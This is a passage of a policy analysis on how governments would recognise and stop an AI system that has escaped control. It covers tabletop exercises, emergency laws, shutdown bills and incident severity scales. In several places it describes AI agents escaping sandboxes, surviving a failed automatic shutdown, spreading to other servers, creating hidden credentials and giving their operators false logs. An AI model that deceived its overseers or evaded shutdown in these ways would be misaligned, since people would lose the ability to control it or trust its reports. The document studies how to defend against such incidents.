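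The Super Intelligence Force's planned early-warning system is probably the most direct way for reports to reach American intelligence agencies, because the director of national intelligence leads the group. But a developer whose model has only tried to escape in a test could think it has no breach, hack or jailbreak to report.

Britain appears to rely more on cooperation. In March 2026 the government's position was that it would legislate on AI "where needed", based on evidence of serious gaps. AISI can discover a problem by testing a model itself, and it is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents, so intelligence officials could plausibly learn of the problem that way. This works less well if the developer is abroad and hasn't given AISI the model.

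The Hugging Face breach shows why speed matters. According to Covino and colleagues, the attack took place on 11 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI may have told officials privately before then, but an official relying on public information could have spent up to ten days looking for a human attacker when there was none.

### A question about coordination

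On 20 February 2026, an MP asked the UK science department how the government coordinates departments' preparations for losing control of AI. Narayan's reply on 5 March was about AISI's research and its funding for alignment work.

Alignment research might prevent an incident, but it doesn't cover how departments would coordinate during one, such as whom the health department should call.

The reply suggests, but doesn't prove, that there was no mechanism. If a suitable committee or plan had existed and been public, the minister could easily have named it. The Cabinet Office's announcement in October that it was working on a response to AI-agent incidents also suggests that there was little to describe in March. But written answers are short, and governments keep some emergency plans secret. The minister may also have focused on the science department's work because the MP had asked that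 department.

The British system gives each kind of emergency to a lead department, so officials have to decide which kind they have. In the invented hospital case, the first sign would be that record systems had stopped working. This would look like a technology failure in the health service, so the health department would probably lead. On the second day, investigators might find that something had broken into the systems. If they suspected a criminal or a hostile state, the police, the Home Office and the security agencies would become more important. On the third day, they might trace the attack to a company's escaped agent, and AISI and the company would then have the most useful knowledge.

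The hospitals would need the same help throughout, and the health department could keep providing it. The harder part would be finding and stopping the agent while officials changed their minds about what it was. Each change could bring in new people who needed a briefing, and some evidence might be too secret to share with all of them. Any estimate of the delay would be a guess, because Britain hasn't publicly tested this.

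### What the exercises found

RAND has tested something similar in the United States. Its "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and put 10 to 16 people in a fictional crisis involving advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In many of the exercises, participants play the president's senior national security advisers.

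*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise that deals most directly with loss of control. RAND ran it four times, beginning in spring 2025. In the first half, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

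Participants wanted to do very different things depending on whom they blamed.

| Suspected cause | What participants favoured | What could go wrong if they were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | The United States could start a war with a country whose help it needs |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China | Countries could waste time looking for a group that doesn't exist |
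| A rogue AI agent | Work with China quickly to lock down networks | The United States could share sensitive information with its attacker |

The last column is an inference, but participants said the responses were largely incompatible. The American government couldn't easily mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Participants therefore wanted much faster ways to find out where an AI agent came from and whether an attack was accidental or intentional.

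They also looked for measures that would be worth taking whatever the cause, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures could help a government cope before it knows what to call the incident.

Participants in the exercise thought the government was poorly prepared to carry out some of the responses. It would have to coordinate with the companies, some of them foreign, that make and operate the systems, and rely on network owners to find out what the AI was doing. Participants wanted lists of the most vulnerable infrastructure, ways to shut down selected systems, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care. In one run, they realised that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet systems they needed for the response.

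All four groups considered international cooperation vital against a rogue agent and wanted a private channel to China set up before any crisis. Respondents to the 2026 survey, however, rated international coordination as the least effective way to reduce catastrophic AI risks. One reason may be that the survey covered catastrophic risks in general, while the exercise involved an agent that was already in other countries' networks.

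The exercise's results call for caution. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what informed people would ask for than of what a real government would do. RAND also wrote a scenario in which the AI had already spread almost everywhere, so participants were bound to find it hard to stop.

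Other games in the series deal with different emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants facing a biological threat wanted better disease surveillance, early warning and intelligence. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) examines 26 games about severe economic disruption from AI, a subject closer to gradual loss of control.

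European exercises provide the best evidence that officials waste time when thresholds are missing. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played members of a Cabinet whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyber attacks. Without agreed triggers for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

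The officials in this exercise had trouble agreeing on when the attacks became a crisis, even though the scenario concerned misuse and nobody had to decide whether an AI system was out of control. A shared definition of loss of control would therefore solve only part of the problem. Governments would also need a trigger based on severity or speed, which could be the same for misuse and loss of control.

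In the scenario, the European officials also had no trustworthy way to check the developer's account of its model's risks. The state had funded the developer, so acting against it would have meant admitting a mistake. A definition wouldn't remove that conflict of interest, though a threshold agreed in advance might make it harder for a minister to delay. In the second half of the scenario, a rival model with similar capabilities became openly available, and the government lost the influence it had held over a single company.

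Canada approached the subject through longer-term scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, summarise a workshop that the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, hosted with a think tank on 26 March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five possible situations in 2030:

- AI capabilities stall at roughly their current level.
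- Advanced AI remains mostly controllable, but society becomes dangerously dependent on it.
- Several rivals control superintelligent systems.
- One actor controls a superintelligent system.
- Nobody controls one or more superintelligent systems.

The second and fifth scenarios describe different risks that other bodies sometimes both call loss of control. In the second, people gradually hand decisions over to AI, and the suggested response is to manage disruption and coordinate regulation. In the fifth, superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, and the suggested response is international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it.

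An incident in which an ordinary AI agent escapes and disrupts hospitals doesn't fit neatly into the second or fifth scenario. It would be too sudden for the second, and the agent would not be nearly capable enough for the fifth. The workshop's recommendations are mostly about preventing future dangers, so a planner couldn't use them to decide who should respond if such an incident happened next week.

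The Institute for Security and Technology also ran two exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident. It found a knowledge gap between AI researchers, who focus on technical details, and policymakers, who often lack a general awareness of what loss of control is or could involve. Policymakers who lack this awareness can't easily notice when a colleague is using a different definition.

### What has gone wrong in practice

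The strongest evidence of failures comes from real incidents, such as OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September. The clearest real case of a definition leaving out an important event is the Hugging Face attack, which California's reporting law didn't cover. Even if the law had covered it, a report might not have stopped the attack, because the developer would have filed it afterwards.

The exercises are weaker evidence of failure, because the real officials in three European countries who lost time for lack of an agreed trigger were responding to a fictional crisis. The 2026 survey is weaker still. According to its summary, respondents were clear that no institution could act on a warning sign of loss of control, but the detailed results attribute the hardest safety concerns to "a smaller but insistent group".

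The claim that differing definitions would delay a real national response is still an inference. Published accounts attribute the 2026 incidents to weak security and failed safeguards, and don't describe departments arguing over what to call the incidents. This is only slightly reassuring, because people stopped the agents before any government publicly had to manage a national emergency.

RAND has suggested rerunning the Robot Insurgency exercise with participants who can identify the attacker quickly. If they still struggled to choose a response, that would suggest the problem wasn't mainly a lack of information. Governments could run a similar exercise with and without an agreed trigger, and compare how long participants take to make their first decision.

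## Gaps in legal authority

Suppose a government is warned about an escaped AI system and decides to stop it. If the developer is able and willing to stop the system, officials may only need to ask. If the developer refuses, can't act, or doesn't control the computers the system is running on, officials need legal powers to order somebody else to act, such as a data centre operator or an electricity company. Each law that might give them these powers has its own test, and few of the tests mention AI.

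### The Brown University scenario

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether American officials could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. It uses RAND's definition of loss of control and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power quickly within the law.

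The argument uses the case of a moderately capable agent on identifiable hardware rather than a threat to civilisation, because officials facing such a threat might disregard the legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates extra credentials for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

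The developer's licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The firm is in charge of the agent but doesn't know anything is wrong. The data centre operator could switch off the machines, but it would be cutting off a paying customer over an accusation it might not be able to check.

Colgan and colleagues list six responses, starting with the mildest.

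| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer or the firm running the agent | The agent hides its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers that the developer doesn't control |
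| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force companies to disconnect it from the internet | Network companies and the data centre | Officials must reach many companies, using legal powers that are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the agent uses computers abroad |

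The first three responses depend mostly on companies acting voluntarily. If companies don't act, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route. They call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

Officials would reach the last response only after the others had failed. Those could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, or because the agent has turned the developer's monitoring and credentials against it. They could also fail because people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control, and differences between official definitions could directly contribute to that delay. A capable agent might cause several of these failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

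The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the agent may be hard to find, the site may have backup power, or it may be unclear what the law says or which institution would act. Finding the agent is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many smaller and less visible sites could host it.

American grid rules were not written for the possibility that officials might urgently need to disconnect an industrial customer, or that a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then a rogue AI agent could have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster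 than officials can find it and issue an order.

American courts have acted quickly against ordinary criminal software. In the Coreflood case in 2011, a federal judge let the Justice Department replace the servers that controlled a network of infected computers and send those computers a command to stop. But in that case the government had people to sue, 13 unnamed defendants it accused of fraud and illegal interception. In the Brown scenario, the disguised payments look like fraud, but the firm doesn't know about them and the agent isn't a legal person. Prosecutors could instead ask for a warrant to seize the servers as property used in a crime. They would still need a crime, and American computer crime law generally requires somebody to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so the lack of a sponsor would be a problem for prosecutors as well as for intelligence analysts.

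### American emergency laws

The main emergency statutes have quite different tests. The table applies them to the agent in the Brown scenario, which is in the United States and has no foreign sponsor.

| Law | What must be happening | What officials could do | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act (emergency) | The president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe | Send staff, supplies and money | Yes, but officials couldn't use it to stop the agent |
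| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" comes wholly or substantially from abroad | Freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | No |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War, or an electricity emergency such as a shortage | Order temporary connections and the generation or delivery of power | Probably not |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | A malicious electronic act, a physical attack or a solar storm endangers the grid | Order measures to protect or restore the grid | Perhaps, if the agent endangers the grid |
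| Communications Act, section 706(d) | War or a threat of war | Close facilities for wire communication | No |

The Stafford Act has the broadest definition of an emergency, but its powers are the least useful for this purpose. It provides for disaster relief, so the government could use it to help hospitals cope but not to order a company to switch off a server. The Act's other category, a "major disaster", covers natural catastrophes, as well as fires, floods and explosions from any cause. If an AI agent wiped every hospital record in a state, that would therefore not qualify as a major disaster, though an explosion it caused at a chemical plant could.

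The emergency economic powers law gives the government strong powers over property and payments, but only if a threat comes largely from outside the United States. If the agent rented servers in several other countries, government lawyers could argue that the threat now met this requirement, but the agent would also be harder to stop.

Congress wrote the grid powers in section 202(c) to keep electricity flowing. Officials might hope to stretch the section's reference to emergencies from "other causes", but a federal appeals court made this harder in September 2026. It rejected an Energy Department order that had stopped a Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, from retiring in May 2025. The court ruled that the department's reading of "emergency" invited "frequent federal interventions" that the statute didn't support, as Howland (2026) reports in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying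 coal plant retirement as overstep*. It called the provision "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to Frazier (2026), in *Court kills Trump's emergency coal order*.

Section 215A is the closest fit. Once the president has identified a grid security emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can issue orders without notice or a hearing, for up to 15 days at a time. The agent in the Brown scenario has access to utilities, so it might create such an emergency. But lawyers would have to decide whether a misaligned agent's act can be "malicious", a word that is also a problem for British risk planners. The order would also have to protect the grid, so the section wouldn't apply if the agent threatened only hospitals.

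None of these five laws clearly lets officials stop a domestic agent with no foreign sponsor. The federal cybersecurity agency doesn't fill the gap either, because its emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies.

### When the government switched off two models

In June 2026 the American government got two frontier models taken offline within hours. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

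The government didn't publish the Anthropic export controls directive or its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent these "is informed" letters to companies exporting chips to China, but Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the directive's use of export law unprecedented.

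The power depends on what counts as an export, regardless of whether anyone has lost control of an AI system. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the department feared that Chinese and Russian intelligence services could get the models and that people could use them for cyber attacks, concerns that this reference classifies as misuse.

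Even for misuse, the legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits a model's weights best, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners using American software online, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access.

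Export law would be even more awkward to apply to an escaped model. If a model copied its weights to a server in another country, the transfer would closely resemble an export. But the Trump administration rescinded the rule that put weights on the control list, so the Commerce Department would first have to impose a new control. It would then have to decide who the exporter was, since nobody had sent the weights.

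The order worked quickly because Anthropic complied and ran the models itself. Neither condition would help in the Brown scenario, where the developer has no control over the adapted agent.

### Who would have to prove what

Several bills would create or shape legal authority to stop dangerous models. The most direct is the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI Systems* (2026).

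The bill's possible triggers include conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, both far below California's thresholds for a catastrophe. Other possible triggers are loss of control and an AI system's efforts to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown order, and for these the government might not have to prove any harm. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

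Anthropic's draft would put a much heavier burden on the government than the Lieu-Moran bill would. Stanciuc reported that, under the draft, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, the Secretary would decide, and a company that disagreed would presumably have to challenge the decision afterwards.

| Bill | Who has to show what | How it might work in the Brown scenario |
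|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security decides that a trigger has occurred | Poorly: the developer can't stop the adapted agent, and the firm running it is probably too small |
| Anthropic's draft | The government shows a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Poorly: hundreds of break-ins might not threaten enough deaths, injuries or damage |
| FRONTIER Act | A very large developer satisfies a licensed assessor that its models' risks are acceptable | Poorly: the assessment comes too early and might not cover the firm's changes |
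| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The government shows that a developer released a model without taking part in federal testing | Poorly: the developer may have done all the required tests |

The Lieu-Moran bill is the best of these for an escaped agent that its developer can still reach, because it covers how to stop a system as well as who decides. But its duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the mid-sized firm in the Brown scenario would probably fall outside it. A mandatory shutdown switch wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't work on a copy that somebody else runs.

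The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put more of the burden on companies by requiring a developer to submit to an assessment or test before it had caused any harm. This is sensible because the developer knows its own model best. But an assessment would be little help against an agent that escapes months later.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to carry out the decision. The Brown scenario supports this criticism. Even if the Secretary and a judge agreed to act within an hour, someone would still need to find the right servers and be legally required to switch them off.

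### The United Kingdom

British ministers have much broader emergency powers. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as any of these:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security.

Damage to human welfare can include deaths, injuries, and disruption to health services, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy, whatever the cause. If the agent in the Brown scenario seriously threatened British hospitals, ministers could treat the situation as an emergency without deciding whether it was an attack or an accident. The security part of the definition is narrower because it covers only war and terrorism. If an agent stole defence secrets without anyone directing it, and nobody's welfare was at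 risk, the theft would be neither war nor terrorism, and probably not an emergency under the Act.

In an emergency, the government can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning or destroying property. It could presumably order a data centre to disconnect a customer. Ministers first have to satisfy three conditions:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
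2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it.
3. The need for them is urgent.

Ministers can meet the necessity test if existing law might not be effective enough, if relying on it would risk serious delay, or if finding out whether it applies would take too long. The third condition fits an AI incident well, since lawyers could easily spend days on that question.

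The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations must be proportionate to the emergency. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

These powers could be fast enough for an agent that spreads over several days, but probably not for one that spreads in an hour. Ministers also lack practice with them. Even during Covid-19, they relied on public health law and a new Act instead. The first British order to shut down an AI agent could therefore also be the first real use of these powers.

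The Act is much less useful before an emergency. A test in which a model often escapes from its sandbox doesn't show that serious damage is "about to occur". A gradual loss of control might count as a "situation", but it would be unlikely to meet the urgency requirement.

Calling AI a chronic risk has no direct legal effect. The Act's definition doesn't refer to the National Risk Register or the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, so ministers could use emergency powers against an AI agent even though AI is on the chronic list. The indirect effect may be larger. The Act requires local bodies such as councils, police forces and parts of the health service to assess the risk of emergencies and plan for them. These bodies take guidance from the national register, so they are less likely to have planned for something it doesn't describe as an emergency.

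In 2026, the Cabinet Office launched a call for views on a review of the Act. The reviewers could ask how quickly officials could draft regulations, and whether to prepare an order to data centres in advance. They don't need to add AI to the definition of an emergency, because the definition already applies whatever the cause.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would create a more specific power. It would bring large data centres under cyber security regulation, and a minister could direct regulated companies to take steps necessary for national security, such as isolating high-risk systems. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

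This would make emergency regulations unnecessary in some cases, but it might not fit the Brown scenario. The bill mainly protects regulated companies' own systems. The agent is a paying customer whose break-ins happen elsewhere, so the data centre could argue that nobody had compromised its systems. Ministers would also have to frame the incident as a national security threat, which is easier if it affects the electricity supply than if it affects a few private clinics.

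### The European Union

Under the AI Act, the European Commission has strong powers over the companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to the source code. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the Commission can tell the company to reduce the risk. It can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These demands are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

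The Commission has to show a systemic risk or a breach of the company's duties, so the wider legal definition matters more than the one in the Code of Practice. Because it doesn't have to prove that anyone has lost control, the Commission could act against a model that had shown dangerous behaviour in tests, even if nobody had suffered harm.

These powers are better suited to a dispute with a company than to an emergency. An evaluation takes time, and recalling a model from the market doesn't delete copies that are already running. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An unreleased model that escaped from a test might therefore fall outside the Act, even though the Code asks companies to manage risks during development. An order to cut power to a data centre would probably have to come from a national government.

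### A model that moves between civilian and military use

The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on how people use a system, not who built it. A private contractor's system can be exempt, and an army's system can be covered if the army also uses it for something else. The same model can therefore gain or lose the exemption when its use changes.

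| Stage | Does the AI Act apply? | Who could most easily order a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a general-purpose model in the EU | Yes | The Commission |
| A defence ministry builds a system on it purely for military planning | Not to the ministry's system, but still to the model that the company sells | The military chain of command |
| The ministry lends the system to a civilian agency for flood relief | Yes, even if the loan is temporary, although the duties depend on the type of system | The civilian agency or a national regulator |
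| The system returns to purely military use, then escapes to rented civilian servers | Unclear | Perhaps the server company, if anybody tells it |

In the last stage, the ministry could argue that the system is still military and therefore exempt. A regulator could reply that nobody is using it for a military purpose any more. The exemption's wording doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that somebody is using the system for some purpose. The ministry might also want to keep the escape secret, so the regulator might not learn of it until civilian networks began to fail.

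The Commission could still question the company about the underlying model, but the fault might lie in changes the ministry made. The company may not know what those changes were.

American law divides civilian from military use in a different place, which could create directly conflicting requirements. The Lieu-Moran bill's shutdown requirement would clash with NSPM-11, the memorandum against letting companies disable the military's AI. Unless Congress added an exception, a developer with a military contract could have to assure Homeland Security that it can switch off a model it has promised the Pentagon it can't disable.

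Britain has less of a problem in an emergency because the Civil Contingencies Act doesn't distinguish between military and civilian causes. Ministers could use the same powers whether the agent came from a bank or an army base.

### The case for narrow powers

The June order shows how a government could misjudge a model's risk. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable 5's safeguards in a way that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said that the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared. The government relaxed the controls after about two weeks, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. If Anthropic was right, customers around the world lost a service over a small flaw.

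Abuse is also a risk, though it is harder to prove than error. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber capabilities. The order also came during a legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Hegseth celebrated the order. None of this proves a political motive, but a private letter with no published standard makes it very difficult for outsiders to tell whether there was one. Even Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models if it is part of a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

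The coal plant case is a similar warning about broad emergency laws, because a right to challenge an order is worth much less if the challenge takes more than a year. The essay *The President and the Power Grid*, in the Michigan Law Review, discusses the case as part of a growing assertion of presidential power over the grid. The government lost in court, but Frazier reports that by then the plant had stayed open for 468 days past its planned retirement, and that six other plants were still under similar orders.

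A shutdown could also harm people who depend on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. Switching off a model that helps run a water system could cause the kind of disruption that officials wanted to prevent. Cyber security teams were using the models affected by the Anthropic suspension to protect networks, and one commentator warned during the suspension that a blunt restriction could "hurt defenders" and "slow patching", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

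Cutting power to data centres can destabilise the grid. When data centres in Fairfax County, Virginia, all switched to backup generators at once, the grid operator and local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts (Quartz, 2026). *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes a loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data centre demand in Virginia, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Officials who abruptly disconnected several large data centres to stop an agent could therefore endanger other people's electricity supply, and the agent might keep running on backup generators.

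These are good reasons to limit a shutdown power, but a high threshold for harm would be a poor limit. If officials had to prove that more than 50 people were about to die, they might have to wait until an agent had spread too far to stop. They could instead have the power to disconnect particular copies of the agent on identified servers for 24 hours, with a judge reviewing the order before any extension. They would only have to show that the system was threatening serious harm and that the people responsible couldn't reliably stop it. A mistaken order would then usually interrupt one company's work for a day, although a hospital using the same servers would still need a backup.

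## Shared definitions, and the case for keeping them different

Even with better powers to disconnect an AI agent, officials would have to agree on when to use them. The simplest proposal is for every government body to adopt the same definition of loss of control.

### One definition for everyone

Somani and colleagues at RAND recommend that governments, developers and others agree on a clear definition and on criteria for detection. The criteria probably matter more, because two officials could use the same definition and still disagree about whether an incident fits it.

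The wording would have to serve a laboratory test, a court case and an emergency plan at once.

The UN panel's wording, that people can't reliably "direct, constrain or stop" a system, is a good starting point for a shared definition. A tester could measure reliability by sending a hundred stop commands and counting how many work. But a court would have to decide whether 95 out of 100 counts as reliable, and a planner would learn nothing about the damage that losing control could cause.

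A more precise definition might require that an AI system keep running for more than 15 minutes after the people responsible for it try to stop it. Testers could check this in a sandbox, and lawyers could check a company's logs. This definition would exclude Replit's deleted database and include OpenAI's September escape, when the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

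However, this version would miss the agent in the Brown University scenario for weeks, because the agent sends its owner false logs, so nobody tries to stop it. The drafters could extend it to systems that hide what they are doing, but then a model that conceals minor cheating on a test would count too. Neither version covers a gradual loss of control, in which people may never try to stop anything. Neither would help a minister decide whether to warn hospitals, so planners would still need a separate measure of severity.

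Government bodies that share a definition also share its mistakes. New York seems to have lost its own trigger for some near misses when it adopted California's wording.

### A scale with duties attached

A graded scale would let each body keep its own job while using the same levels. For example, a regulator could require a report at level 2, and a planner could alert hospitals at level 3. Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control are a step towards this, but they aren't tied to any duties.

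The best-known scale of this kind is for nuclear accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes it in its *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. The scale has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate an event by its effects on people and the environment, the state of the radiation barriers, and the state of "defence in depth", the layers of protection that should prevent an accident. They can therefore rate an event in which a safety system failed but nobody was harmed.

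An AI scale could usefully copy this. OpenAI's September escape did no known harm, but on such a scale the failed automatic shutdown would count as a loss of defence in depth.

The nuclear scale, though, is meant to tell the public how serious an event is, and it doesn't trigger any action. Countries use it voluntarily. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) advises against using a rating to decide on an emergency response, because responders have to act before officials rate the event. At Fukushima, Japan began evacuating people on the day of the earthquake, 11 March 2011, but didn't raise its rating to level 7 until 12 April.

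The American scale for cyber incidents works quite differently. It gives federal agencies a common view of how severe an incident is, how urgently they must respond, how senior the people in charge should be and how much to spend, according to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The levels run from 0 to 5. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft that the federal cybersecurity agency published for comment, explains what happens at two of them:

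- At Level 2, the plan starts to apply, and agencies may use some of its arrangements for working together.
- At Level 3, the event becomes a "significant cyber incident". Agencies typically use the whole plan, and may set up a coordination group that includes CISA, the FBI, intelligence officials and the agencies responsible for the affected industries.

Two or more agencies can also request the coordination group, so one sceptical department can't easily prevent the others from meeting.

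An incident reaches Level 3 if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as the economy or public health, even if the harm hasn't happened yet and nobody intended it. The invented hospital agent, which disabled record systems and caused eight deaths, would almost certainly qualify. American officials could therefore start coordinating without deciding whether anyone had lost control of an AI system.

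The cyber scale would be less useful for OpenAI's September escape, which put few outside computers at risk. It also wouldn't give officials the legal powers they lack, because the plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. A good AI scale would cover near misses, as the nuclear scale does, and assign duties, as the cyber scale does.

Statutes can also attach duties to levels. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and in both cases the deadlines help only if the event qualifies as a reportable incident.

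### Gruetzemacher's classes

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University has designed a scale specifically for loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, he starts from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s distinction between cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". Governments need a response plan for the first kind, but they have to prevent the second because no response would work.

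Whether an AI system is impossible to stop or only extremely costly to stop can depend on the infrastructure around it. For example, if engineers equip power stations with physical off switches that no software can override, a system that takes over the grid becomes extremely costly, rather than impossible, to stop. Planners can therefore use the distinction to decide what to build.

Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely costly cases by how the system behaves. In an adversarial case, the system works against people's attempts to control it. In an accidental case, the trouble comes from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them. Each kind has three classes of response.

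| Class | What the incident justifies | If the system is adversarial | If the loss is accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant limits on infrastructure | Watch it more closely and isolate particular systems | Automatic off switches and points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Divide or shut down networks and deny it computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks |
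| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cut off power and industrial production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shut systems down in several countries at once |

Accidental cases need circuit-breakers, which trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices crash. Adversarial cases need measures that senior officials authorise and keep in place until they are sure the threat has gone.

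Gruetzemacher's test depends on what the system does, so a misaligned agent that fights back is adversarial even if nobody intended it to fight back. This solves one problem with the British risk register, where it is unclear whether a misaligned agent is "malicious".

The classes would be harder to use in an emergency. An incident is Class 1 if it is serious enough to justify restricting infrastructure, but a minister would be consulting the scale to find out whether restrictions are justified. Officials would need separate indicators for each class, such as how many data centres the agent had reached. Gruetzemacher accepts that the boundaries between classes are unclear, and he leaves detection and verification out of the framework.

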